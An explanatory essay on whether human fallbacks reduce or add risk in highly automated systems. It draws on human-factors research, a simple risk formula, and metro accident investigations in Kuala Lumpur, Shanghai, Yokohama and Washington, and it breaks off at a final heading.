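# Whether keeping a human fallback makes highly automated systems less safe

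## What a human fallback is, and when it adds or removes risk

A human fallback is any arrangement by which people take over all or part of a task when the usual automation fails or somebody withdraws it. One example is an airline pilot watching an autopilot. Another is a post office that sorts its letters by machine but keeps the old sorting frames and enough people who know how to use them. The usual argument for such arrangements is that two chances to get something right are better than one. The opposing argument, which comes from engineering psychology and is more than forty years old, is that once the machine does the task well enough, the person in reserve is out of practice, may step in when nothing is wrong, and gives the designers a reason to worry less about the machine.

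The pilot is a live backup, a person on duty who must take over within seconds or minutes during the operation. The post office has more time. Its fallback is reserve capacity, meaning the skills, staff, equipment and legal powers that let an institution run the task without the automation, even if nobody stands by on an ordinary day. Reserve capacity protects the reversibility of delegation, which is the practical ability to take a task back from a machine after handing it over. An organisation can have either kind of fallback without the other. A taxi firm might put a safety driver in every self-driving car and still be unable to run its business if the software were withdrawn for a year. The worry about rusty and hasty people applies mostly to live backups.

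How much a system needs a human fallback depends on what it does by itself when something breaks. A safe state is a condition that the system can enter unaided and in which little harm can follow. For example, if the flame in a gas boiler goes out, a valve cuts off the gas, so the house gets cold but there is no explosion. Degraded mode is a way of running a system by hand, or with reduced protection, after part of the automation has failed. When a supermarket's tills go down and the cashiers add up prices on paper, the shop keeps selling, but more slowly and with more mistakes. A safe state gives up the service to keep people from harm, whereas degraded mode keeps the service going with some of the protection lost.

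A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to a person. A takeover is unneeded if the automation would have completed the operation safely, but the person at the controls often cannot know this at the time. Some driverless vehicles have a more limited fallback called remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or answers questions but does not steer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

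*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the case against live backups. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

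Taking over from an automated system requires manual control skills. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, a process called skill decay, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over. Taking over is also harder than routine control because something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

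Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm hasn't had that time, and can act quickly only on very little information. Another worry was that the next generation of operators would never have run plants by hand, as the first people to watch automated plants had.

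Watching is no easier. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer has the job because it can weigh more variables, faster, than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time. Later researchers used the term "automation complacency" for the way people become less watchful of a machine that is nearly always right.

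Bainbridge did not recommend removing human operators. The remedies in the paper depend on how quickly a failure develops and whether the system can be shut down easily. If shutdown is simple and costs little, it should be automatic. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. If a process can run safely without intervention for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, it needs an automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For intermediate cases, Bainbridge proposed heavily drilled responses that give operators more time, practice on realistic simulators, and perhaps a short period of manual control in every shift. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation,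 which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge ends the paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. This observation separates live backups from reserve capacity, although Bainbridge did not use those terms. A later review of three technology-dependent fields, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

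### When the extra person pays

Whether a particular live backup helps can be partly calculated. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each candidate's chances of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, along with how often failures occur, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones. A live backup adds a person to the machine rather than choosing between them, so the formula below is an adaptation of their method.

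Let *a* be the chance that the automation fails in a given operation, *c* the chance that the person catches such a failure and puts it right, and *f* the chance that the person spoils an operation that would have gone well. Treat all bad outcomes as equally bad for the moment. Then:

Risk without the person = *a*

Risk with the person = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The term *a*(1 − *c*) covers failures that get past the person, and (1 − *a*)*f* covers harm that the person creates. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the benefit of having the person, *ac* − (1 − *a*)*f*. This benefit is zero at the break-even point, *a* = *f*/(*c* + *f*). The person reduces risk if the machine fails more often than this and adds risk if it fails less often. Because *f* is usually far smaller than *c*, the break-even failure rate is close to *f*/*c*. It does not depend on whether the machine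 is better than a human doing the whole job, which is the threshold people tend to use.

The figures in this table are invented. They show what happens over a million operations.

| | Fairly good automation | Very good automation | Very good automation, person can only stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| *c* | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *f* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
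| Bad outcomes without the person | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures the person catches | 8,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound operations the person spoils | 990 | 100 | 1 |
| Bad outcomes with the person | 2,990 | 107 | 8 |

With the fairly good automation, the person cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.3%. With the very good automation, the person multiplies the risk by about eleven, despite being a tenth as likely as in the first case to spoil a sound operation. The person neither adds nor removes risk if the automation fails in about 1 in 800 operations in the first case, or about 1 in 3,000 in the second.

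The lower value of *c* in the second case reflects what Bainbridge described. Suppose an operator oversees twenty runs a day for 230 days a year. The fairly good machine would fail about once a week. The very good machine would fail about once every 22 years, so many operators would retire without seeing a failure. The failures that remain after years of improvement are also likely to be ones nobody foresaw, which are hard to rehearse.

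As automation improves, *f* does not fall to match, because every sound run is another chance for the person to interfere. Failures also become harder to judge correctly when they are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that when real hazards are rare, an automatic warning system that seldom misses one will raise many more false alarms. The same is true of a person. If a machine fails once in 100,000 runs and its operator wrongly suspects trouble in one sound run out of a thousand, the operator will be wrong about a hundred times for every correct suspicion.

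The live backup in the last column reduces risk because the operator can put the system into a safe state. *f* is the rate of unneeded takeovers multiplied by the chance that such a takeover ends in harm. An operator who can steer, brake, accelerate and override the protection has many ways to turn a false suspicion into an accident, while one who can only order a safe stop mostly causes a delay. Even if the operator in the last column takes over needlessly as often as the one in the middle column, the system is still slightly safer than the machine alone. However, an operator limited to ordering a stop can catch only the failures that stopping would fix, and stopping would fix none of them for an aeroplane in flight.

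The break-even point also moves when the harms are unequal. If a failure of the automation kills hundreds of people and a spoiled operation dents a bumper, the person can be worth keeping at a much lower value of *a*. In the middle column, keeping the person would reduce expected harm if an uncaught failure did more than about 33 times the damage of a spoiled operation.

The formula uses the same value of *a* whether or not the person is there, and no choice of numbers will fix this weakness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors engineering tends to treat variability in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, when it is an asset that the usual safety measures depend on. If that is right, operators may prevent some failures before anybody counts them, through small adjustments that *c* doesn't include. An engineer who measured *a* with operators present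 and then removed them could see more failures than expected.

### Backups that backfire

The presence of a person can also push *a* the other way, because a designer who counts on the operator to catch failures may accept a machine that fails more often. Suppose, in another invented case, that a designer has to keep the risk at or below 1 in 100,000 and believes the operator will catch nine failures in ten. The designer would then accept automation that fails once in 10,000 runs. If the operator really catches three in ten, the system fails seven times in 100,000 runs, which is seven times the limit, not counting the operations that the operator spoils. This false confidence is separate from *c* and *f*, and it can do damage even if the operator never touches the controls.

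The political scientist Scott Sagan treated this as one of three ways that adding safeguards can reduce safety. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites, the obvious response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, could raise the risk it was meant to lower. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explained the three mechanisms with examples from other settings.

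Common-mode error occurs when a backup shares a weakness with the system it backs up. The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part disabled them all. Similarly, an operator who reads the same faulty sensor as the automation will probably go wrong too. An average value of *c* hides this problem, because the operator may catch most failures but miss the ones that matter.

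Social shirking means that each checker checks less carefully because others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody caught the mistake. Automation complacency looks much the same, except that people rely on a machine instead of other reviewers.

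Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is in place. Norman gives the example of a mechanical system with a second limit detector, whose users become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. False confidence is the same response to a safeguard among designers.

The size of these effects is less certain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards should not be treated like spare components that do not affect one another, but pointed out that Sagan's striking results depended on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six has zero effectiveness. Bunn changed one assumption and let each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current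 value. Total effectiveness then rose well above Sagan's peak and later declined without collapsing. With a reduction of 5%, it climbed to nearly 100% and stayed there over the whole range that Bunn plotted. No public data existed to choose between these curves, so Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to test their guards. Similarly, the invented table above shows that a live backup *can* add risk, but not how often one does.

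### Laboratory evidence

Experiments can at least provide some evidence about *c*. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block, and the software missed some of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The experimenters had told all the participants that the software was not completely reliable.

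One group used software with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. The other group used variable software that alternated between those two rates. The share of the software's misses that people caught did not differ significantly between the groups in the first block, but it did in each of the next eleven. People with the variable software were soon catching more than 80% of the misses, while the rate for those with the constant software stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

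In a journal article the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. They also found that when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the software behaved. So people in this experiment became complacent only when they had another task to attend to.

These results only partly fit the claim that *c* falls as *a* falls. Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 56% or 88% of the malfunctions. Its constant reliability was what reduced attention. Both rates are also far below those of a working metro or autopilot, and the experimenters could only suggest that complacency would persist at 99% and above. In another experiment in the same report, people who alternated between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes of manual work did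 not get significantly worse at the manual work. The groups had six members each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives some support to Bainbridge's idea of regular turns at the controls.

A larger body of research examines the effects of raising the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task machines take over, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation, and its results popularised the term "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Higher degrees of automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and with worse performance when people had to resume the task after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine experiments). In the experiments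 that compared machines that analyse information with machines that also choose the action, the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. The meta-analysis used rankings because few of the original studies had reported effect sizes. Its coefficients therefore show how consistently people did worse but not how much worse, so they can't be used to work out a value of *c*.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the evidence came largely from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Jamieson and Skraaning considered those four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear operators. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the five studies, worse in another, and no different in the other three. These results are a fair challenge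 to the general theory, but they provide little evidence about human fallbacks. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published a fuller test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which used a full-scope nuclear simulator and expert operators and reported no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including members of the team behind the meta-analysis, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. Their strongest objection was that the automation, a computerised system that helped operators follow procedures, kept working throughout, while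 the failure was in a plant valve. Such an aid may well help operators deal with a stuck valve, but that reveals little about how they perform when the automation itself fails. The operators' own ratings also showed more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question remains open for complex real work, which seems right.

Research on driving shows a similar disagreement. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies conflicted. Some had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on how often drivers look away from the road were also mixed.

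## Driverless metros: collisions after staff took over by hand

Metros are a good test of the case against human fallbacks because some already run without staff on board, and because a train, unlike an aeroplane, can stop. Collisions in Shanghai in 2011 and Kuala Lumpur in 2021 appear at first to support that case strongly, since both happened within an hour of staff taking over from a failed automatic system. How much they prove depends on what the staff had to take over and how much of the system was still working when they did.

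### Grades of automation and train protection

Stene (2018), in *Automation of the rail*, describes the scale that railway engineers use, which has five grades.

| Grade | Who drives | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight | Everything, without automatic protection |
| 1 | A driver, with automatic protection | Everything else |
| 2 | The machine, between stations | Start the train, work the doors, watch, and take over in an emergency |
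| 3 | The machine | Work the doors and deal with emergencies |
| 4 | The machine | Nothing, as the train needs no staff on board |

A grade 2 train has a driver on board who is ready to take over. At grade 4, the only people watching are control room staff, who supervise the whole line.

Driving and protection are separate functions. Automatic train operation drives the train, starting it, holding its speed and stopping it at the platform. Automatic train protection limits what the driver can do, whether the driver is a person or a machine. It tracks every train's position, sets each one a speed limit based on how much clear track lies ahead, and brakes any train that exceeds its limit. On one Japanese line, cable loops along the track send the limit to the train and pick up a signal that shows its position. On many newer metros, each train reports its own position by radio. This is more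 exact and lets trains run closer together, but a train whose equipment has failed may stop reporting.

When the equipment on a train fails, the train is meant to brake to a halt. A stopped train is usually safe, because no other train can hit it as long as the system or a controller keeps other trains off that stretch of track. The exceptions are when staying put is dangerous, such as during a tunnel fire, or when passengers decide to leave the train.

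Unattended (grade 4) lines are a small but fast-growing part of the world's metros. They totalled 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the length of all metro lines, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, which summarises a study by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) and the consultancy Roland Berger. An earlier UITP report had put the share at 7%. Around 50 projects under way would add another 1,751 km by 2030.

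No good accident rate exists for these lines. The closest substitute is UITP's claim, repeated by Stene, that no automated metro anywhere had had a significant accident, or any accident with casualties. The claim was wrong when UITP made it. Stene also mentions a train in Osaka that hit a buffer at the end of the 1980s and injured a few dozen people. This is almost certainly the accident that Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) dates to 5 October 1993, with 215 people injured, in its list of serious accidents, *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故*.

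Even a record with no fatal accidents would be hard to interpret. Stene gives a rate of 1.07 fatal collisions or derailments per billion train-kilometres for Europe's main-line railways in 2016. If 300 trains a day ran in each direction on all the unattended track that existed in 2023, they would cover about 370 million km a year and, at the main-line rate, have one fatal accident roughly every two and a half years. A few years without one would therefore be weak evidence that unattended trains are safer. Unattended lines also differ from older metros in more than automation. Nearly 80% of their stations had platform doors when Stene wrote, and these keep people off the track whether or not the train has a driver.

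### Kuala Lumpur, 24 May 2021

Trains on the Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur run unattended. Each has two onboard computers that control it and communicate with the operations control centre, and it can run on either. About two weeks after the collision, the transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented the findings of a government investigation. The most detailed accounts are in Mohsen (2021), *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*, and the Selangor Journal.

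At 6.26 pm one of the computers on Train 40 failed. Staff took the passengers off and sent the train towards the depot under automatic control, using the second computer. At 8.13 pm that failed too, and the train stopped automatically, as designed, in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The control centre could no longer move it. Someone had to reset both computers and drive the train to a point near Dang Wangi station, beyond Kampung Baru, where it could rejoin the automatic system.

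The job went to a hostler, the operator's term for an employee who drives trains by hand. Meanwhile, controllers protected Train 40 by placing a manual reservation on the route, which held Train 81 and its 213 passengers at KLCC. Train 81 waited about ten minutes, according to Malay Mail.

The hostler then drove Train 40 north, back towards KLCC, instead of south. Numbers in the tunnel identify each section of track, and reporting them would have shown the controllers where the train was and which way it was going. The hostler did not report them, perhaps because it was too dark to read them, and the controllers did not ask for them. They lifted the reservation without confirming that Train 40 was back under automatic control. Train 81 left KLCC in automatic mode, and the trains collided in the tunnel at 8.33 pm by Malay Mail's account, twenty minutes after the second computer failed.

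Reports disagree about the injuries. Mohsen wrote that 64 passengers went to hospital, including six with serious injuries who needed intensive care. Malay Mail described more than sixty as seriously injured. The Sun (2021) reported 260 injured, 47 of them seriously, but Train 81 was carrying only 213 people. The difference is exactly 47, so the newspaper may have counted the serious injuries twice. If so, everybody on board was hurt to some degree, and the lower figures cover only those who needed hospital treatment.

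Train 40 had gone from grade 4 to close to grade 0 on the engineers' scale. The hostler was driving by sight in a dark tunnel, and only a reservation that a controller could cancel kept other trains away. A driver on a grade 1 metro never works like this on a normal day, because the protection is always on.

The investigators made 23 recommendations. Five were due within three months and eleven within three to six, according to Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021). The New Straits Times (2021) reported that the first batch included high-powered lights for hostlers and a second hostler, acting as safety and compliance officer, whenever anyone drives a train by hand in a tunnel. By September the operator had carried out all five short-term measures, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021).

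The second hostler is a backup for the backup, and is open to Norman's objections about people who check each other's work. Two people in the same cab can misread the same dark tunnel. The arrangement is more likely to work if the second person has a separate job, such as reading out every section number to the control centre, and the lights should help both of them. Isham Ishak, who led the investigation, said there should have been a checklist, and that staff need a procedure everyone understands because these computer failures seldom happen. Bainbridge made much the same point about process plants.

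### Shanghai, 27 September 2011

Two trains collided on Shanghai's Line 10 when the line was only a year old. The investigators' findings show that the trains had drivers that afternoon, although a news report reposted by Chinaacc (2011) called the line China's largest fully automated one. The people who lost their usual equipment were mainly the dispatchers, and the accident did not involve anyone boarding an unattended train to rescue it.

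Wu (2011), in *Negligence cited in subway accident*, summarised the findings on a collision between two metro trains. About 40 minutes before the collision, construction work at Xintiandi station cut the power to the signalling. The backup power system had been installed incorrectly, so the signalling went down and the line switched to manual control. Dispatchers began directing trains by telephone. They ordered one train to stop in the tunnel between Laoximen and Yuyuan stations and sent a second train towards it. The second driver braked on seeing the first train, but hit it at 35 km/h. Nobody died, but the collision injured 295 people, about 70 of whom were still in hospital ten days later.

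The dispatcher broke the rules by giving orders without knowing exactly where the trains were, and station staff broke them by accepting those orders. Shine's *Human error blamed for Metro crash* explained that when trains run without signals, staff should let a train into the section between two stations only after the train in front has left it. If they had followed this rule, running the trains by telephone would have been slow but safe. The trains were already running at reduced speed, according to the Associated Press (2011).

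Luo Yanyun, a railway researcher at Tongji University, told Shine that dispatching by telephone is usually a metro's last choice and is relatively unsafe because it depends on people. Luo thought the staff should still have avoided the accident, and blamed it on weak management and poorly skilled staff in a network that was growing too fast. The operator admitted to Shine that it worried about inexperience in key positions. It is more likely that many of the staff had never learned the manual method properly than that their skills had decayed, because the line had been open for only a year.

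Of the people involved, only the driver acted as a live backup in the usual sense. Braking did not prevent the collision, but it must have made the impact less severe than at full speed. A correctly installed backup power supply might have kept the signals on, and then nobody would have needed the telephones.

### Whether the people were the problem

Both accidents happened after a switch to manual working, and both involved human mistakes that the automatic system would normally have prevented. But the staff had lost train protection as well as automatic driving. Testing whether people who rarely drive trains are dangerous would require comparing them with people who drive every day and have also lost train protection.

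The Japanese ministry's list includes two accidents of this kind on conventional railways. In May 1991, an equipment fault on the Shigaraki line left a departure signal stuck at stop. A train left without the substitute method that staff were supposed to set up for keeping trains apart, and it collided with an oncoming train, killing 42 people and injuring 628. In February 2002, a driver on the Kagoshima line in Kyushu was following a procedure for running without the normal separation between trains. The driver mistook a signal meant for the train in front, accelerated and ran into that train, injuring 134 people. Both railways had drivers on every train, so these accidents show that running without protection is dangerous even for people who drive trains every day, although two cases do not show that practice makes no difference.

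Nobody publishes a count of the manual recoveries that go well, either. The Kuala Lumpur collision was the first of its kind in 23 years of operation, according to The Sun. If hostlers had recovered one train a month over that time, the rate would be one collision in about 280 recoveries. If they had recovered one a week, it would be one in about 1,200. The formula in the previous section requires this rate, which the operator could probably calculate from its logs.

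In Kuala Lumpur, the hostler's task was to get the line running again. Nobody had to step in to prevent an accident, because Train 40 had already stopped by itself and had no passengers. Train 81 was at a platform, where its passengers could have got off and gone home by bus. The decision to carry them past a train whose position nobody had confirmed made the collision possible.

Stopping the service would not have removed every risk. If the controllers had kept Train 81 at KLCC, Train 40 would still have been heading towards it. But the hostler would have been approaching a stationary train at a lit platform rather than a moving one in a tunnel, and the controllers could have emptied Train 81 first. In Shanghai, the dispatchers could have brought each train to the next station, one at a time, and closed the line until the power came back. That would have seriously disrupted a crowded city,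 but people would mostly have lost time.

These collisions are therefore good evidence against hurrying to restore service by hand while passengers are still travelling, but much weaker evidence against having people available. A train whose two computers have failed cannot leave a tunnel on its own, so someone eventually has to retrieve it.

### When the automation caused the accident

Two accidents in Japan happened while the trains were under automatic control. Neither killed anyone, and the larger one injured about as many people as the collisions in Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai.

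The first was in Osaka in 1993, when an automated train on the Nankō Port Town Line ran past its stopping point at the Suminoekōen terminus and hit the buffer. Japan Today reported that investigators blamed a system glitch. The line had run with staff on board for its first ten years and went fully unattended in October 1991, less than two years before the accident. It reopened after about six weeks, with crew on the trains until February 2000. The staffing dates come from an unofficial guide, Japan Trains Live's *Nankō Port Town Line*.

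The second accident is much better documented. On 1 June 2019 a train with 25 people on board left Shin-Sugita station in Yokohama in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) lists 17 people injured, 12 seriously. The train began to move at 20:14:57. Eight seconds later it was travelling at 25 km/h, and a second after that it had stopped.

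The cause was a broken wire. Two wires carried the signal for which way the motors should turn, one for outbound trips and one for inbound. The outbound wire had rubbed against a metal rail in an equipment compartment since the train was built, and it broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. The train continued outbound because the motor controller stored the last direction it had received and kept using it. The inbound wire worked normally on the way back. At Shin-Sugita the train should have switched to outbound, but with the outbound wire broken, the controller used the stored direction, which was now inbound.

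The station equipment did not detect the problem because it read the train's direction from a different pair of wires, which correctly showed outbound. The train had a device for detecting backward movement, but it worked only when the motors were receiving a direction command, and they were receiving none. The company's older trains did not keep the last direction command in memory and would not have moved.

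The investigators traced this partly to how several companies had divided up the design. The operator thought the train's manufacturer was responsible for making the parts work together, while the manufacturer said it could not understand all the functions of the automatic system. The motor controller with the memory and the approach to detecting backward movement both came from ordinary railway trains. The investigators wrote that a crew would be expected to notice such a fault and stop the train, whereas an unattended train has to detect it automatically. The designers had removed the driver without replacing everything the driver did. This mistake differs from the false confidence that a live backup can cause, and it supports the argument in *The ironies of human factors* that people do protective work which nobody writes down.

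With this particular fault, a driver would probably have stopped the train in time. Kiyoshi Umehara, a railway journalist quoted by grape Japan, thought a driver would have noticed the problem immediately and stopped quickly. The train travelled about 25 metres before it hit the buffer. If it accelerated steadily and could brake at one metre per second squared, a driver who braked within about five seconds would have prevented the collision. Five seconds is not long, but a train that sets off backwards is easy to notice, and the driver only has to stop it.

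That does not mean it would have been worth putting drivers back permanently. Yokohama's operator used them temporarily, reopening the line three days after the accident with drivers in control, about 60% of the usual number of trains and gentler acceleration, Japan Today reported. The company's president said there was a limit to what replacement buses could do. Having enough people who could drive the trains gave the operator reserve capacity. The drivers had time to make test runs before carrying passengers, and they did not have to take over a moving train in an emergency.

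Meanwhile, engineers changed the trains so that the motors would not run without a direction command and the emergency brake would come on if a train moved without one. The station equipment now took its information from the wires that controlled the motors. Ministry staff attended overnight tests in late August, before automatic running resumed. By then, a ministry panel had checked Japan's other unattended lines. The panel's summary, MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第３回）概要* (2019), recorded that the systems on those lines would either prevent a reversal or protect against its dangers, so the lines could end the extra monitoring of departures introduced after the accident.

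Once engineers have found a fault of this kind, they can remove it from every train, and a driver kept on board to guard against it would then rarely be needed. It is harder to know how many similar faults remain. Osaka kept crews on its trains for more than six years after its accident, and Washington returned to manual driving for far longer after a crash in 2009. Yokohama was preparing to resume automatic running within three months.

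### Getting people off a stopped train

However good the automation, someone has to help passengers when a train cannot move. After the Shin-Sugita crash, controllers received a warning that the emergency brake had operated, but they learned what had happened from a passenger on the intercom and from station staff. The station staff boarded three minutes after the crash. The train doors no longer lined up with the platform gates, so staff opened a gate that happened to face a door in the first car and led people out through it. Ambulance crews arrived at 20:30, and the last of the injured was out by 20:56. There were too few staff to record everyone's details, and the company later printed contact cards to hand out in any similar accident.

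That train was at a station. If an unattended train stops between stations, no staff are on board to explain the delay or persuade people to stay in their seats. After a while in the heat or the dark, some passengers may force a door and start walking along the track. The train is then no longer in a safe state, because those passengers may be next to a live power rail or in the path of trains on the other line. The control room has to cut the power and stop traffic in both directions, which may strand more trains between stations with impatient passengers on board.

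Loudspeakers and intercoms can give the operator some time, but it also needs staff who can reach a stalled train quickly and lead people out on foot. These staff are a human fallback too, but few of the objections to live backups apply to them. They do not need to watch a screen for hours or take control of a moving train, and they can practise an evacuation on any night when the line is closed. The sooner they can arrive, the less pressure controllers face to send somebody into the tunnel to drive the train out by hand.

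## Washington Metro: fifteen years of driving by hand, then a return to automation

Washington's metro, Metrorail, switched to manual driving after a fatal collision in June 2009 and restored automatic driving line by line between December 2024 and June 2025. Every train had a driver throughout. In automatic mode the trains ran at grade 2, with the driver as a live backup. When the automation failed in 2009, the driver could do very little, but Metrorail's drivers also served as reserve capacity and could take over almost immediately afterwards to keep trains running.

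### Fort Totten, 22 June 2009

The most detailed account of the collision is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB traced the collision to an electrical fault in one section of track near Fort Totten station.

Normally a transmitter at one end of a section of track sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters, its wheels divert the signal from the receiver, and the system records the section as occupied. In this section the equipment had begun to produce a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the system recorded the section as empty even with a train on it. It had failed to detect almost every train for five days.

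An undetected train receives no speed command, so it brakes automatically. Earlier trains had apparently had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again, but train 214 stopped entirely inside the faulty section. It had entered at about 25 mph, although the system was allowing 45. Its driver was driving by hand, against the rush-hour rules, because of doubts about whether the automation would stop the train at the right point along the platform. The NTSB concluded that train 214 stopped there because it was going so slowly, but added that congestion could also have slowed an automatic train.

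Train 112 was following in automatic mode. It stopped at first, as it should have, and the driver told the passengers there was a train ahead. About 17 seconds later, the system now treated the track as clear and authorised 55 mph, and the train accelerated. It hit train 214 at about 49 mph. The driver and eight passengers died, and 52 people went to hospital.

Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed down, and the NTSB concluded that the driver had braked too late to prevent the collision. Because of a curve, the driver could have seen part of the stopped train from 1,180 feet away but all of it only from 470 feet. Braking at 470 feet would have cut the collision speed to about 24 mph, and braking three seconds later to about 44 mph. These figures imply that the train needed roughly 600 to 700 feet to stop, so a driver who braked within six or seven seconds of first being able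 to see part of the stopped train could probably have avoided the collision.

That would have meant disbelieving the system based on a partial view. Drivers on a busy line often see another train ahead, and this driver had probably watched the automation stop and restart the train many times. In Yokohama, a driver would have felt the train set off in the wrong direction, but at Fort Totten nothing looked wrong until the automation failed to brake, when hardly any time was left. The NTSB cited the 1993 article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh to explain why people miss failures in systems they trust.

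Controllers and maintenance technicians had more time but did not find the fault either. The control centre received about 8,000 alarms a week from track circuits, and its software could return a circuit's display to normal before a controller had acknowledged the alarm. The NTSB decided that nobody could have expected the controllers to pick out the alarm for the faulty circuit. The maintenance staff had the best chance of finding the fault. After two near-collisions in 2005 caused by the same kind of fault, the transit agency had written a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. If crews had used it after their recent work near Fort Totten, they would have found the fault before the accident.

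### Why the agency could change over at once

After the collision, the agency ordered drivers to run every train by hand until it could be sure of the automatic system. It did not have to recruit or retrain anyone first, because every cab already had a qualified driver and working controls. The rule requiring automatic driving applied to the rush hours, which suggests that drivers had some practice driving by hand at other times.

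In the usual manual mode, Washington's drivers also kept their train protection, as on a grade 1 metro, unlike the staff in Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. However, the fault at Fort Totten was in that protection, so somebody driving train 112 by hand would have received the same permission to go at 55 mph. A driver who had to choose the speed might have been more watchful or slower, but the measure that dealt directly with the danger was the agency's limit of one train at a time in the section where the accident had happened. Driving by hand was more of a precaution against undiscovered faults.

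The agency had come close to losing some of its ability to run trains by hand in the 1990s. From 1988 it scheduled a weekly period of manual driving so that drivers could get used to it, and from 1991 drivers also took the first trip of each morning by hand, in case of slippery rails or tools left on the track overnight. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), managers ended both practices in November 1995 and banned manual driving except in emergencies. They wanted to prevent flat spots on the wheels, which some evidence linked to manual driving, but did not wait for tests to find the cause.

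Trains overran 14 platforms in the 17 days before the ban, nine on the first day after it, and 85 in December. Reported flat spots also rose slightly, from 82 in the six weeks before the ban to 92 in the six weeks after. The NTSB acknowledged that other factors may have contributed, but it found no sign that managers had looked at the figures.

On a snowy evening in January 1996, train T-111 overran two stations. At the second, Rockville, its front car stopped outside the station limits, so the train lost its 59 mph speed limit and accelerated to 75 mph. The driver reported the speed to the control centre twice. The controller left the train in automatic mode, and later said the situation had not seemed enough of an emergency to risk losing the job by overruling the automation. The train ran past the platform at Shady Grove and hit a standby train parked beyond it, killing the driver. The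 people in reserve had noticed the problem in time to act, but management had taught them not to. The NTSB asked the agency to make sure drivers could develop and maintain their manual driving skills, which the agency needed all of them to use thirteen years later.

### The cost of driving by hand

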